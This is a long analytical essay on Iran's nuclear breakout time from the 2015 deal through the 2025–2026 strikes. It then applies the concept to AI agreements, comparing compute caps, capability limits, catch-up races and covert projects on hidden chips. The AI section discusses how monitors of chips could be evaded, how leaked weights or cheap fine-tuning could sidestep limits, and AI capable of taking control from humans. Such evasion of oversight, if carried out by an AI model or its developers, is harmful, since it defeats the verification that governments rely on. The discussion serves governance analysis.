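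The deadlines, though, began only when the IAEA asked for access. Nothing in the deal limited how long American agencies could spend checking their own information, or how long the IAEA could take to decide that it had a case. If those two steps took six months, the 89 days of formal procedure would end in the ninth month. This is a serious objection for ambiguous cases, but it has little force against the case that the year was designed for, in which Iran either reconnects thousands of centrifuges in front of inspectors or expels the inspectors. The defence of the official figure published by Brookings relied on that difference, arguing that 13,000 extra centrifuges would be hard to miss, whatever one thought of the IAEA.

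The final deal made it easier to agree on action than the critics had expected. Hayden and his co-authors assumed that the United States would have to persuade Russia and China to vote for new sanctions, which would add at least a few more months. PJ Media made the same point with North Korea, which the Security Council had been sanctioning for almost nine years without stopping it. The negotiators avoided this problem by reversing the vote. If any of the powers reported a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could veto that resolution, so any one of them could restore the sanctions alone. Diplomats called this "snapback".

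A government still had to be willing to trigger snapback. Perkovich and colleagues worried that trade with Iran would give other countries, including parties to the deal, a commercial reason to ignore violations. Iran had also announced that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments. Snapback was therefore a poor response to a few hundred kilograms of extra uranium, because it might cause the breakout it was supposed to prevent. Landau thought that after so many years of talks, the negotiators would be inclined to overlook violations.

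The action then had to work in time. Menendez had told Kerry that every set of sanctions took at least six months to become enforceable, and longer to enforce. Subtracting six months from the 262 days in the budget leaves fewer than three months for economic pressure to change Iranian leaders' minds. Antony Blinken, Kerry's deputy, offered a partial reply, according to The Iran Primer. He said the United States would suspend its sanctions rather than end them, so it could restore them faster than it could impose new ones. But companies would need time to leave Iran, and Perkovich and colleagues added that an economy strengthened by years of trade would feel the sanctions less.

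The bigger doubt was whether sanctions could stop a breakout, however long it took. The Wisconsin Project quoted the Princeton physicist Robert Goldston, who called it "illusory" to expect sanctions to reverse a decision to break out within a year. Kerry had told Menendez that if Iran openly broke out, "sanctions are not going to be what make the difference", and that the United States would probably respond at once, though he did not say how. Samore had been more direct, saying that a year's notice would give "more than enough time to destroy the facility".

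If the United States planned to answer Iranian cheating with force, a year was more than enough time, because bombing a known plant takes far less. Hayden and his co-authors doubted that it would use force. They wrote that the United States had made arms-control agreements with all kinds of adversaries and had never used force when one of them cheated. Ten years later, American aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The Wisconsin Project thought that a one-year deal necessarily relied on the threat of force and that some of the deal's supporters had not noticed this.

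Both sides were partly right, because twelve months is too short for sanctions to work alone and longer than an air strike needs. The extra months would let a president try sanctions and diplomacy first, gather allies, and order a strike only after those efforts had visibly failed. With two months' warning, a president would have to choose almost immediately between bombing and doing nothing.

The same months were also meant to discourage Iran from trying. Wendy Sherman, the chief American negotiator, wanted any breakout to be so slow and conspicuous that it would have "no chance of success", as Albright quoted her in testimony reproduced on acamedia.info (2014). Deterrence requires less of the response window than the critics assumed, since Iran's leaders need only fear that others will act. But they have to believe the threat, and Menendez thought their fear of sanctions, which had brought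 them to the negotiating table, would fade once the sanctions were gone.

### What would happen after year ten

The limits would end in stages. From year eleven Iran could start enriching with advanced centrifuges if it removed IR-1s of equal output, so the breakout time would stay at about a year through year thirteen. In years fourteen and fifteen Iran could raise its output. The Arms Control Association expected the breakout time to remain longer than two to three months in those years, partly because the 300 kg cap would still apply. By the formula, this estimate holds as long as Iran's output stays below about four times the old limit. After year fifteen the caps on the stock, the enrichment level and the number of sites would lapse.

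In his April interview, Obama said that in years 13, 14 and 15 Iran might have advanced centrifuges that enriched uranium quickly, and that breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero". Republicans, including John Boehner, the Speaker of the House, seized on this, BTPM (2015) reported. Marie Harf, a State Department spokeswoman, said that the president's words were "a little mixed up" and that he had been describing a world without a deal, according to Grabien's *Marie Harf*. Her account does not match the transcript, in which Obama went on to say that breakout times might be much shorter in years 13 and 14, and then explained why he could accept that.

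The forecast was sound for the years after the caps ended. Iran designed the Natanz plant to hold 50,000 centrifuges. If it filled the plant with only IR-1s and kept to the 300 kg limit, the formula gives a breakout time of about five weeks. After year fifteen, Iran could lawfully stockpile enough low-enriched uranium to cut that to under two weeks, and inspectors might need that long just to notice. Dennis Ross, a former Obama adviser on the Middle East, concluded in the Washington Institute's *Preserving the JCPOA Means Sending Iran the Right Deterrent Signals* that breakout time would be essentially zero by 2030 at the latest, even if Iran kept every term.

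The administration's main answer was that Iran was already two to three months from a bomb's worth of uranium, so a deal that ended with Iran back at that point would have given over a decade of safety with no loss of warning time. That August, in an interview quoted in TheBlaze's *Obama* (2015), Obama supposed that the longer breakout time lasted 15 years and then fell back to its current level, and asked, "why is that a bad deal?" He said that breakout time would shrink anyway without a deal, as Iran installed better machines, and that a president in year fifteen of the deal would have the same military options he had and know far more about Iran's programme.

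Officials also stressed that some of Iran's duties had no end date. Moniz called the deal "a forever agreement, in a certain sense", because Iran would accept the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives IAEA inspectors access to undeclared sites. In the White House's *Background Press Call on the Iran Framework Negotiations*, a senior official spoke of a "soft landing" as Iran earned back the world's trust.

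The comparison with 2015 is fair up to a point, but Obama's question assumed that breakout time would return to two or three months, whereas he had earlier forecast that it would be close to zero. The difference matters because two months leaves some time to act, while two weeks leaves almost none. The promise of permanent inspection was also weaker than it sounded. Perkovich and colleagues noted that the deal obliged Iran to begin ratifying the Additional Protocol after eight years, but not explicitly to bring it into force. Eisenstadt added that a large lawful industry would make a secret plant harder to detect by creating more background "noise".

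Ross wanted the next president to say plainly, and well in advance, that the United States would respond to a move towards a weapon with "force, not sanctions", because by then there would be no time to try anything slower. He did not argue for scrapping the deal. The United States left it in 2018, before any of the main nuclear limits had expired.

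## What Iran's breakout time left out, and what happened to it after 2018

The deal's twelve-month breakout time was how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, working openly at plants the inspectors knew about. It did not cover building a usable weapon, work at secret sites, any bomb after the first, or whether Iran's leaders wanted a bomb. Each omission could reasonably be defended in 2015, but most of those defences assumed that breakout time would stay long, and it shortened after 2018.

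### The weapon

*Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Levite and Dalton, 2026), lists five things that a state close to a bomb has to work on: the nuclear material, a warhead, a missile or aircraft to carry it, a military organisation able to look after it and use it, and a political strategy. Analysts usually measure only the material, because it is a bottleneck that outsiders can observe and count fairly well. The IAEA's mandate also covers only nuclear material and related activities, and no other international body is responsible for checking the rest.

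Critics of the deal thought this was its central flaw. JINSA's *Leaving the JCPOA Behind* (2020) argued that the deal restricted only one of three necessary elements, leaving out weapon design and loosening the rules on missiles. This overstates the gap on weapon design, because the deal did prohibit some activities useful for making a warhead, but inspectors could not check those prohibitions the way they could check a cylinder of uranium gas. JINSA also pointed to the nuclear archive that Israel seized from Iran in 2018, which showed more extensive weapons work than Iran had admitted. It concluded that Iran might need only months to build a working device once it had the material.

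The best argument for leaving weapon-building out of breakout time is that enrichment is the last stage at a known site. The Arms Control Association's *Constraining Iran's Nuclear Potential in the Absence of the JCPOA*, a 2024 paper by Kelsey Davenport, describes the window for action as closing when Iran moves its weapons-grade uranium elsewhere to build a weapon. Iran would still need months to finish a bomb, but other governments might not know which building to watch or strike. Leaving those months out is therefore cautious, because governments can't count on being able to use them.

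Enrichment was the slowest step in building a bomb only while the deal was in force. Levite and Dalton define a "threshold" state as one that could have a nuclear device roughly three to six months after deciding to build it. By early 2024, Iran needed about a week to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, so breakout time had come to measure the shortest step.

Iran could also shorten the time it would need to build a weapon from enriched uranium, without changing its centrifuges. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review, reports that American and Israeli intelligence detected such work from about March 2024. Iranian scientists were doing computer modelling, research on metals and work with the conventional explosives that a nuclear device uses. American officials did not think Iran had decided to build a weapon, but by July the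 intelligence agencies had dropped their usual statement that Iran was not doing the key work. Iran then reportedly began looking at a crude device that it could build faster. This work did not change the breakout figure, but the article names it as a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025.

### Secret sites

Breakout time also leaves out sneak-out, in which a country enriches uranium at a hidden plant. The usual defence of this omission is that, under the deal, inspectors monitored the supply of uranium and centrifuges that such a plant would need. Levite and Dalton add that working in secret would presumably take longer, though they think estimating how much longer would be extremely difficult.

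The formula shows how much this defence depended on the deal's other limits. Two hidden cascades of IR-2m centrifuges, about 340 machines doing 4 SWU a year each, would need more than three years to produce one bomb's worth of uranium starting from the 300 kg of low-enriched gas that the deal allowed. Starting from uranium at 60%, they would need about three and a half weeks, not counting setup time. A small secret plant therefore became much more useful to Iran once it had a large stock at 60%.

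Davenport likewise argued that with better centrifuges, Iran would need fewer of them and could use a smaller building that is harder to find. She also described a mixed route, in which Iran would take highly enriched uranium from its declared stock and finish enriching it at an undeclared site. Inspectors would notice the missing cylinders, but they would not necessarily know where they had gone.

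### Several bombs, and the wish for one

Under the deal, Iran would have needed longer to enrich uranium for a second bomb than for the first, because the first would use up its small stock of enriched uranium. Each later bomb would take the permitted centrifuges about fourteen months, starting from natural uranium. Without extra centrifuges, enriching enough for five bombs would have taken more than five and a half years. By early 2024, according to Davenport, Iran could enrich enough for five or six in a month. The time needed for one bomb's worth had fallen about fiftyfold, and the time for five nearly seventyfold.

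Counting only the first bomb makes sense if the aim is to stop a state from ever having one, because a response that succeeds before the first bomb also prevents the others. But a state with a single device would use it up by testing it, and Levite and Dalton doubt that any state would be content for long with a device it could not deliver. For a government that wants a small arsenal, the five-bomb figure is the better guide.

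Breakout time also ignores intention, as Davenport acknowledged, though she still thought it useful for tracking technical progress. The case for ignoring intention is that leaders can change their minds much faster than they can install a thousand centrifuges. But without considering intention, the measure does not distinguish a worrying state from a harmless one. Levite and Dalton think Japan, which has separated plutonium since the 1970s, could probably develop a weapon within months, but there is little public evidence that it plans to.

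Iran stayed close to a bomb without building one. *Timing bombs and the temporal dynamics of Iranian nuclear security* (Beasley and Mehvar, 2024) concludes that renewed sanctions pushed Iran to "accelerate, but not dash". Iran had halted its organised weapons programme in 2003 but kept the option of restarting it, a strategy specialists call hedging. Its intentions were not fixed, however. After Iran and Israel attacked each other directly in April 2024, an adviser to the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Iran would have to change its doctrine if its existence were threatened. In January 2025 the American intelligence agencies judged that pressure on Khamenei to restart the weapons programme was growing. Breakout time did not reflect this change, and anyone relying on Iran's past restraint would have missed it.

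### From twelve months to a week

| Date | Time to one bomb's worth | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the interim deal of 2013 | 2–3 months | large stock, about 10,200 centrifuges enriching |
| While Iran kept to the deal | about 12 months | limits on stock, machines and enrichment level |
| September 2020 | about 4 months (JINSA) | low-enriched stock rebuilt |
| Early 2024 | about a week (Arms Control Association) | uranium at 20% and 60%, better centrifuges |
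| November 2026 | no figure anyone can verify | no inspection of the stock since June 2025 |

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and reimposed American sanctions. Breakout time was then about what the negotiators had intended. Iran waited a year while the remaining parties tried and failed to make up for the economic damage. Starting in 2019, Iran openly exceeded the deal's limits, step by step.

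Iran first exceeded the 300 kg cap, went back to enriching up to 20%, and restarted the Fordow plant. Davenport considered these breaches quickly and fully reversible. Iran then moved on to things it had not mastered before 2015. It enriched to 60%, ran advanced centrifuges on a large scale, arranged them so that it could switch quickly between enrichment levels, and experimented with uranium metal, which a warhead needs. Iran could ship the uranium out again, but it would still know how to make it, so Davenport thought it highly unlikely that any new agreement could restore a twelve-month breakout time, even with limits like the old ones.

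The year of warning had no bearing on how the deal ended. That year was meant to give other governments time to respond if Iran cheated, but one of those governments, the United States, left the deal. Beasley and Mehvar describe the agreement as a mechanism that tied the pace of Iran's nuclear work to the pace of sanctions. When the United States restored the sanctions, Iran had much less reason to keep its side of the agreement.

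JINSA, which supported the withdrawal, would answer that the limits were temporary and breakout time was going to shrink anyway. But the deal was meant to keep it at about a year until at least 2026, and it had already fallen to four months by September 2020. A fairer defence of breakout time as a measure is that no undetected dash took place. Other governments could see the warning time shrinking for years, and the steps that shortened it were mostly public, but they did not agree on a response. The deal's snapback procedure could have restored UN sanctions in about six weeks, but they came back only in September 2025, more than six years after Iran's first breaches.

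The slowest path through the Joint Commission and the Security Council takes 103 days, which the four-month breakout time of September 2020 would still just have covered. By 2024, breakout time was one week, too short for any path and no longer than Eisenstadt's estimate of the time others would need just to notice a breakout. Citing security, Iran closed its nuclear sites to inspectors on 14 April 2024, the day after it fired missiles at Israel. Davenport pointed out that even a few days' delay of this kind could give Iran a head start. Such a delay would hardly have mattered under the deal, when breakout time was much longer.

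### How the inspectors lost count

The IAEA's inspectors began to lose track of how many centrifuges Iran had in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's monitoring rules. Iran's parliament had required this in a law passed after the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading figure in the old weapons programme. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants, but they lost access to the workshops that made centrifuges. The IAEA's cameras kept running in the workshops for a while, but the agency could not see the recordings. Iran removed the cameras in June 2022 and later let the IAEA reinstall nine of a planned thirty. In 2023 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency could no longer be sure it had accounted for all of Iran's centrifuges.

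The published figure of about a week was therefore sound for the plants that inspectors could visit, but nobody knew how many centrifuges might be elsewhere. The figure depended mainly on the uranium, which inspectors still checked regularly.

The IAEA's count of Iran's uranium ended in June 2025. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day. The United States then struck the underground plants at Fordow and Natanz and the tunnels at Isfahan. By the last estimate before the attack, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Grossi's figure of up to ten bombs comes from dividing that stock by about 42 kg, the amount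 in one significant quantity at that enrichment level.

Inspectors have not seen the stock since then. The IAEA's guidelines call for a check of such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), but by November 2026 inspectors had not checked it for seventeen months. Iran has let them into the Bushehr power reactor, but that holds only low-enriched fuel from Russia. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as admitting that it does not know the new Isfahan plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Because Iran has declared the plant but inspectors do not know exactly where it is, it does not fit neatly into either breakout or sneak-out.

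The first public test of a breakout figure without inspectors came on 21 February 2026, when Steve Witkoff, the American envoy negotiating with Iran, said on television that Iran was "probably a week away" from bomb-making material. Sherman (2026), who checked the claim for PolitiFact, noted that Trump had said the June strikes "obliterated" three nuclear sites, and that there was little public information about what remained. The Jerusalem Post wrote that Iran had no access to its uranium and no machines to enrich it. Darya Dolzikova of the London think tank RUSI added that Iran would still have to build a warhead and fit it to a missile (RUSI, *Trump said he 'obliterated' Iran's nuclear program*, 2026).

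The formula gives a breakout time of a week for 60% uranium and 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges. The arithmetic was correct, but it applied to a working plant with the uranium cylinders at hand, and Iran did not appear to have either.

A week after Witkoff's interview, on 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The first strikes killed Khamenei and other senior officials. The campaign also left the uranium's location uncertain. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security that 265 to 287 kg may lie buried at Isfahan, with as much as 80 kg at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. The Fordow figure is unconfirmed, but 80 kg would be nearly enough for two bombs. Most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of a scuba tank, and American intelligence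 agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

The formula can still be used, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. If Iran has recovered the 60% uranium and is running ten cascades of IR-2ms, enriching enough uranium for a bomb takes five days. With two cascades, it takes three and a half weeks. If the 60% uranium is out of reach and two cascades must start from natural uranium, it takes almost four years. If Iran has no working centrifuges, the formula gives no breakout time until it builds some.

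The term is also now used more loosely. *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time Remains Unchanged*, a May 2026 summary by the aggregator Particle.news, gave an official estimate of nine to twelve months. That estimate includes building a usable device, so it does not mean breakout time has returned to the twelve months of 2015, although a reader could easily think so.

Diplomacy has not reopened the sites. The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The association thought action unlikely because Russia and China can veto any measure. Iran said it would accept inspections as part of a wider agreement. In November it told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening further attacks,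 and a deputy foreign minister said the bombed sites would stay closed until the war had permanently ended. The day before, a former adviser to the supreme leader had suggested enriching to 90% for nuclear propulsion. Stephen, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*, published by Gulf News, found no verified evidence that Iran had used the gap in inspections to move towards a weapon, though such evidence would be hard to find without inspectors.

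Even a new agreement would start from a poor count of Iran's nuclear equipment and material. Davenport reported in 2024, before the bombing, that the IAEA already thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to re-establish reliable inventories of centrifuge parts and uranium ore concentrate. In *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, former officials told Furlong that verifying the uranium itself would now take long and difficult work. Negotiators could write the 2015 limits into a new agreement and still not know how much breakout time those limits would provide.

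### Did a short breakout time invite the attacks?

Scholars disagree about whether being close to a bomb protects a state or endangers it. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found that states in this position were less likely to become targets in disputes. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark argue that being close raises the risk of preventive pressure. Tristan Volpe's argument helps explain why. A state very near a bomb can easily make others believe its threat to build one, but struggles to convince them that it will hold back.

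*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* tests these views on Iran from October 2023 to January 2025. At first the short breakout time seems to have helped Iran. In November 2023 and March 2024 Washington persuaded its European allies not to censure Iran at the IAEA, partly for fear that Iran would expand its programme. This leverage was temporary, and it never worked on Israel, which attacked even though Fuhrmann's conditions for successful deterrence were arguably all present. The article concludes that Iran's programme "invited, rather than deterred, strategic attack".

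Advocates of a tougher policy openly cited the shrinking breakout time. In August 2024, Noronha urged the United States in *Blocking the Breakout* (2024) to declare and enforce a red line soon, because the option would lose its usefulness as Iran advanced. With only a week's warning, a government may have to strike before Iran has decided anything, because waiting for evidence of a decision would take too long.

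Iran's short breakout time gave Israel a reason to attack its nuclear sites, but it does not fully explain the timing. Breakout time was already about a week in early 2024, and Israel did not attack until June 2025. In the meantime, Israel had greatly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally in Lebanon, and destroyed all of Iran's best air-defence systems. Trump had won re-election, and Iran had expanded its work on weapon design. By the time of the attack, attacking had become much less dangerous and the weapons work more alarming.

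Breakout time is even less able to explain the second war, which began after most of Iran's known enrichment capacity had been destroyed. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* argues that Trump had probably chosen war by the end of the last round of talks in Geneva. It adds that the American threat assessment published in March did not indicate any Iranian decision to build a weapon. If that is right, the claim that Iran was "a week away" served more to justify the war than to cause it. The claim was persuasive partly because a similar figure had been true two years earlier and because nobody outside Iran could check the new one.

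The fall in Iran's breakout time from a year to a week probably made military action more likely in 2025, mainly by leaving no time for slower responses. If Iran had still been a year from a bomb's worth of uranium and had no stock enriched to 60%, Israel would have had a weaker case for attacking and the United States would have had more alternatives. But Israel might have attacked a weakened Iran anyway, and a long breakout time, or at least a badly damaged programme, did not prevent an attack on Iran in the 2026 war.

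Davenport warned in 2024 that strikes would set the programme back only temporarily and might push Iran towards a weapon. The physicist James Acton put the odds of an Iranian bomb within three years at 50% in *Iran Will Probably Still Get Nukes* (Bateman and Acton, 2026), a podcast recorded after the second war. Zimmt (2026) reports in *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* that the two rounds of strikes have strengthened calls by some Iranians to abandon the policy of stopping just short of a bomb. In their view, a breakout time of one week had exposed Iran to the dangers of a weapons programme without giving it the protection of a weapon.

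## Four ways to define a breakout time for AI

Analysts argued over nearly every input to Iran's breakout time, but they agreed that it measured how long Iran would need to produce one significant quantity of bomb-grade uranium, starting from the uranium and centrifuges that inspectors had counted. Writers on AI do not agree on the starting point or the endpoint.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, loosely defined breakout time as the time an actor would need to carry out "particular prohibited AI activities". Their examples ranged from North Korea learning to make a chip as good as the H100 to a state building a hidden data centre. Six months later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, described breakout as an attempt to create superintelligence, meaning AI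 substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone else can stop it. Both works come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

At least four different measures are now in circulation. They differ in where the clock starts and where it stops.

| Measure | Starts from | Stops at |
|---|---|---|
| Training-run breakout | chips under monitoring | a finished training run above a FLOP limit |
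| Capability breakout | the best permitted model | a model with a named dangerous capability |
| Catch-up | a secret restart during a pause | the rival's paused frontier |
| Covert project | chips that monitors failed to find | superintelligence |

### From chips to a forbidden training run

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under inspection. The limit would be lower, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place would have to keep them at a declared and monitored site. Training-run breakout time is how long a government would need to finish a run above the limit once it started using those monitored chips for it. Dividing the limit by the chips' combined speed gives a first estimate, much as dividing SWU by centrifuge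 output does for uranium.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict its capabilities before it is trained. They use compute as a proxy because inspectors can count it in advance.

Training compute is a loose proxy for capability. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute would not pause AI, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models below it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at their limit in three years would match one 27 times as large today. Their treaty would therefore also restrict research into better methods and allow only approved techniques in the larger monitored runs.

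Finke also considers an earlier starting point, in which a country outside the agreement has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit but has only begun to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took around four months. Finke therefore recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal, so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of the newcomer, though four months would give them little chance of stopping it.

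### From the best permitted model to a dangerous one

A proposal published online in September 2026 draws most directly on the design of the Iran deal. It was written in a hurry so that it could come out before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi.

An agreement could freeze every company at its present level, ban a named dangerous capability, or cap the chips that anyone may hold. The author thinks these are poor limits because none of them guarantees any warning. A harmless model might still leave a violator only a few months from a dangerous one. The author would instead decide how much warning the world needs, then permit only models from which a skilled, well-funded team would need at least that long to build a dangerous one. The 2015 deal similarly capped low-enriched uranium, which was harmless in itself, because it would save work in making weapons-grade uranium.

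The author worries about an AI system that could take control from humans by itself, or help individuals commit attacks with mass casualties. The author uses two more specific abilities to mark the end of the breakout time. One is full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that develops its own successors without human help. The other is carrying out bioweapon attacks, for example by helping someone create and release a new virus.

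The target is a breakout time of at least two to three years. The author does not expect a response to take that long, but thinks any estimate of AI progress could be badly wrong and wants the actual breakout time to be at least one year. Aiming for three years and getting one would be much better than aiming for one and getting four months. The author admits that the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary, but defends it on the grounds that institutions are slow and many hold top-level meetings only once a year. This argument is weaker than the one for Iran's one-year breakout time, because anyone could add up the deadlines in the 2015 deal, and no AI agreement with such deadlines exists yet.

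Negotiators could adjust both the permitted model and the number of chips. In the author's example, a pause that allows OpenAI's GPT-6 and at most N chips per holder might have about the same breakout time as one that allows models no better than Anthropic's Fable 5.0 and at most 2N chips per holder. The Iran talks involved the same kind of trade between centrifuges and uranium, but there a formula gave the exchange rate. The factor of two for AI is only an illustration.

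The limit would also change. Suppose the strongest permitted model is Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and someone leaks a method that makes algorithms 20% more efficient. The authority running the pause should then strongly consider having Model 8's weights destroyed and returning to Model 7. If someone released an open-weight model above the limit, the authority could not recall it, so it would cut the number of chips that anyone may hold.

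The Iran deal had nothing like this. Its limits followed a timetable fixed in 2015, and the invention of a better centrifuge elsewhere could not reduce the number Iran was allowed. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes closer. It would let the head of the treaty's technical body change the FLOP limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

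The weakest part of the proposal is its starting point. In September the author thought AI was one to two years from full self-improvement at the current pace, and that open-weight models were six to eight months behind the leaders. The author's instinct was therefore to destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But deleting closed models cannot push anyone back further than the best open-weight model. By the author's estimates, that model is between a year and a half and two years and eight months from full self-improvement, if a violator could move as fast as the whole industry does now. That whole range is under three years, and its low end is under two, so limits on chips would have to make up the difference.

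### From a secret restart to a rival's frontier

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, measures the gap between two countries instead of the distance to a fixed danger line. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China both pause development, and the country that is behind then restarts in secret. Catch-up time is how long this follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. The response window is the catch-up time minus the delay before the leader's own restart has an effect. In Gan's illustration, a follower that starts six months behind needs about twelve months to catch up, because it can no longer copy new advances from the leader.

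This definition assumes that the response to a violation is to start racing again. The 1946 report on atomic energy made a similar assumption when it promised the United States time to prepare for atomic warfare. A government that meant to stop the violator would need a different measure, since a follower can catch up before either country has dangerous AI. The paused frontier might also be dangerous already, in which case the violator would have dangerous AI before it caught up.

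Catch-up time also stops being useful when both countries pause at the same level, because it is zero before anyone has cheated. For that case, Gan instead measures how long a violator needs to open a decisive lead.

### From unfound chips to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called Plan A in July 2026, in which the United States and China move their AI chips into data centres that both countries can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. As a worst case, the plan assumes that a rival has hidden the other 1.5% and is using them to train the most dangerous AI it can. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI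 rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage.

In nuclear terms this is sneak-out. It starts from chips that nobody has counted, so the estimate depends on how well the monitors can judge their own failures. Astral Codex Ten treats the decade as a deadline by which the two countries should have got what they wanted from the agreement, above all a way to make advanced AI safe. It is not a response window, because the whole decade could pass without anyone noticing the secret effort.

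### Matching the nuclear terms

| Nuclear term | Nearest AI term | What matches | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge | Chip | inspectors can count it and rate its output | better methods get more out of the same chip |
| Enriched uranium | Weights of permitted models | both store work already done | weights can be copied, and also speed up the remaining work |
| Significant quantity | Prohibited model | both stop the clock | a model has no agreed measure |

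Chips are the closest AI counterpart to centrifuges, and new chips may be easier to control. The September author notes that most specialised centrifuge parts have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. It makes about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. Existing chips are harder to control than Iran's centrifuges were, because the centrifuges stood in two plants and the world's AI chips are spread across many countries and owners.

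The pairing also weakens with time. Producing a bomb's worth of enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,360 SWU, and new discoveries don't lower that figure. If the requirement fell as it does for AI under the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the same product would take fewer than 1,800 SWU a year later.

Enriched uranium is a less close match for permitted model weights. Both give a head start, but Iran could give up its uranium by shipping it to Russia, while a government that handed over a model's weights might have kept a copy. Enrichment also uses up the starting uranium, whereas training a stronger model from an existing one leaves the original intact.

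The September author draws a sharper contrast between uranium and AI. The author says uranium progress is linear, because each pound takes the same work no matter how much has already been made. AI progress, by this account, accelerates, so going from 80% to 100% of the way to danger takes less time than going from 60% to 80%.

The claim about uranium is right if progress means kilograms of finished product, and wrong if it means the level of enrichment. With the deal's 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb to 3.67% takes about ten months, while the last step, from 60% to 90%, takes one week. The higher a limit on enrichment is, therefore, the less warning remains, which is the property the author wants to explain for AI.

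But the last step is short for different reasons. A centrifuge works no faster on 60% uranium than on natural uranium, and the only time saved comes from having little uranium-238 left to remove. A stronger AI model leaves less research to do and also speeds up what remains. Gan assumes that the same chips do research ten times as fast at the top of the capability range as at the bottom. With computing power also growing, a project at full speed spends about fifteen months on the first half of the range and three on the second. These are assumptions for a scenario, but they show why an AI estimate is fragile. An analyst can measure a uranium stock and the speed of the centrifuges separately, but the speed of AI research depends on how capable the existing model is. Misjudging a permitted model's capability therefore distorts the estimates of both the starting point and the speed.

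The September author's point that bombs do not build bombs is stronger. Under the deal, after making enough material for its first bomb, Iran would have needed about fourteen months to make enough for a second. A state that had trained a prohibited model could run as many copies as its chips allowed and set them to work on a stronger one. Those who responded a month late would face one bomb in the nuclear case, and might face a much more capable opponent in the AI case.

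### Four hard cases

Agreements usually run into trouble over cases their definitions don't clearly cover, and those cases differ among the four measures. The table shows how four awkward events would affect each measured time.

| Event | Training-run breakout | Capability breakout | Catch-up | Covert project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap further training improves a permitted model | no change | shorter | shorter | shorter |
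| The leader's weights leak | no change | shorter for whoever gets them | near zero | shorter |
| Far more chips run a permitted model | shorter if they can switch to training | shorter | shorter | no change |
| A state openly seizes monitored chips | already assumed | shorter | shorter, but no longer secret | does not apply |

**Fine-tuning with little compute.** Barnett and Scher warned that if someone could make a model dangerous by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more for a particular purpose, then even a small amount of compute would count as dangerous. The draft treaty has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for this case. Sixteen H100s, which nobody would monitor, could reach that limit in about ten weeks at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. If less compute were enough to make a permitted model dangerous, the violator would never come near the forbidden training run,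 and a breakout time that ends when that run finishes would not capture the violation.

Capability breakout is designed to include this danger, because it treats a model as too close to being dangerous to permit if a few weeks of cheap training could make it so. Someone would still have to discover that the model was that close. Testers can try many kinds of further training on a permitted model, but not every kind a violator might invent.

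**Leaked weights.** A thief would copy the weights, so unlike stolen uranium, they would not be missing at the next inspection. Barnett and Scher judged in 2025 that AI projects were far from being able to keep out a determined state. A theft would not change the training-run figure, because the thief would have the same chips and the limit applies to training, not possession. But if the follower stole the leader's paused model, catch-up time could fall to almost nothing in a day.

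A leak of model weights shortens the capability breakout time of countries that had weaker models and increases the number of possible violators. The strongest party's breakout time would stay the same, so a single published figure would miss most of the change. A covert project would gain a great deal, because its hidden chips are scarce and stolen weights would spare it much of the training.

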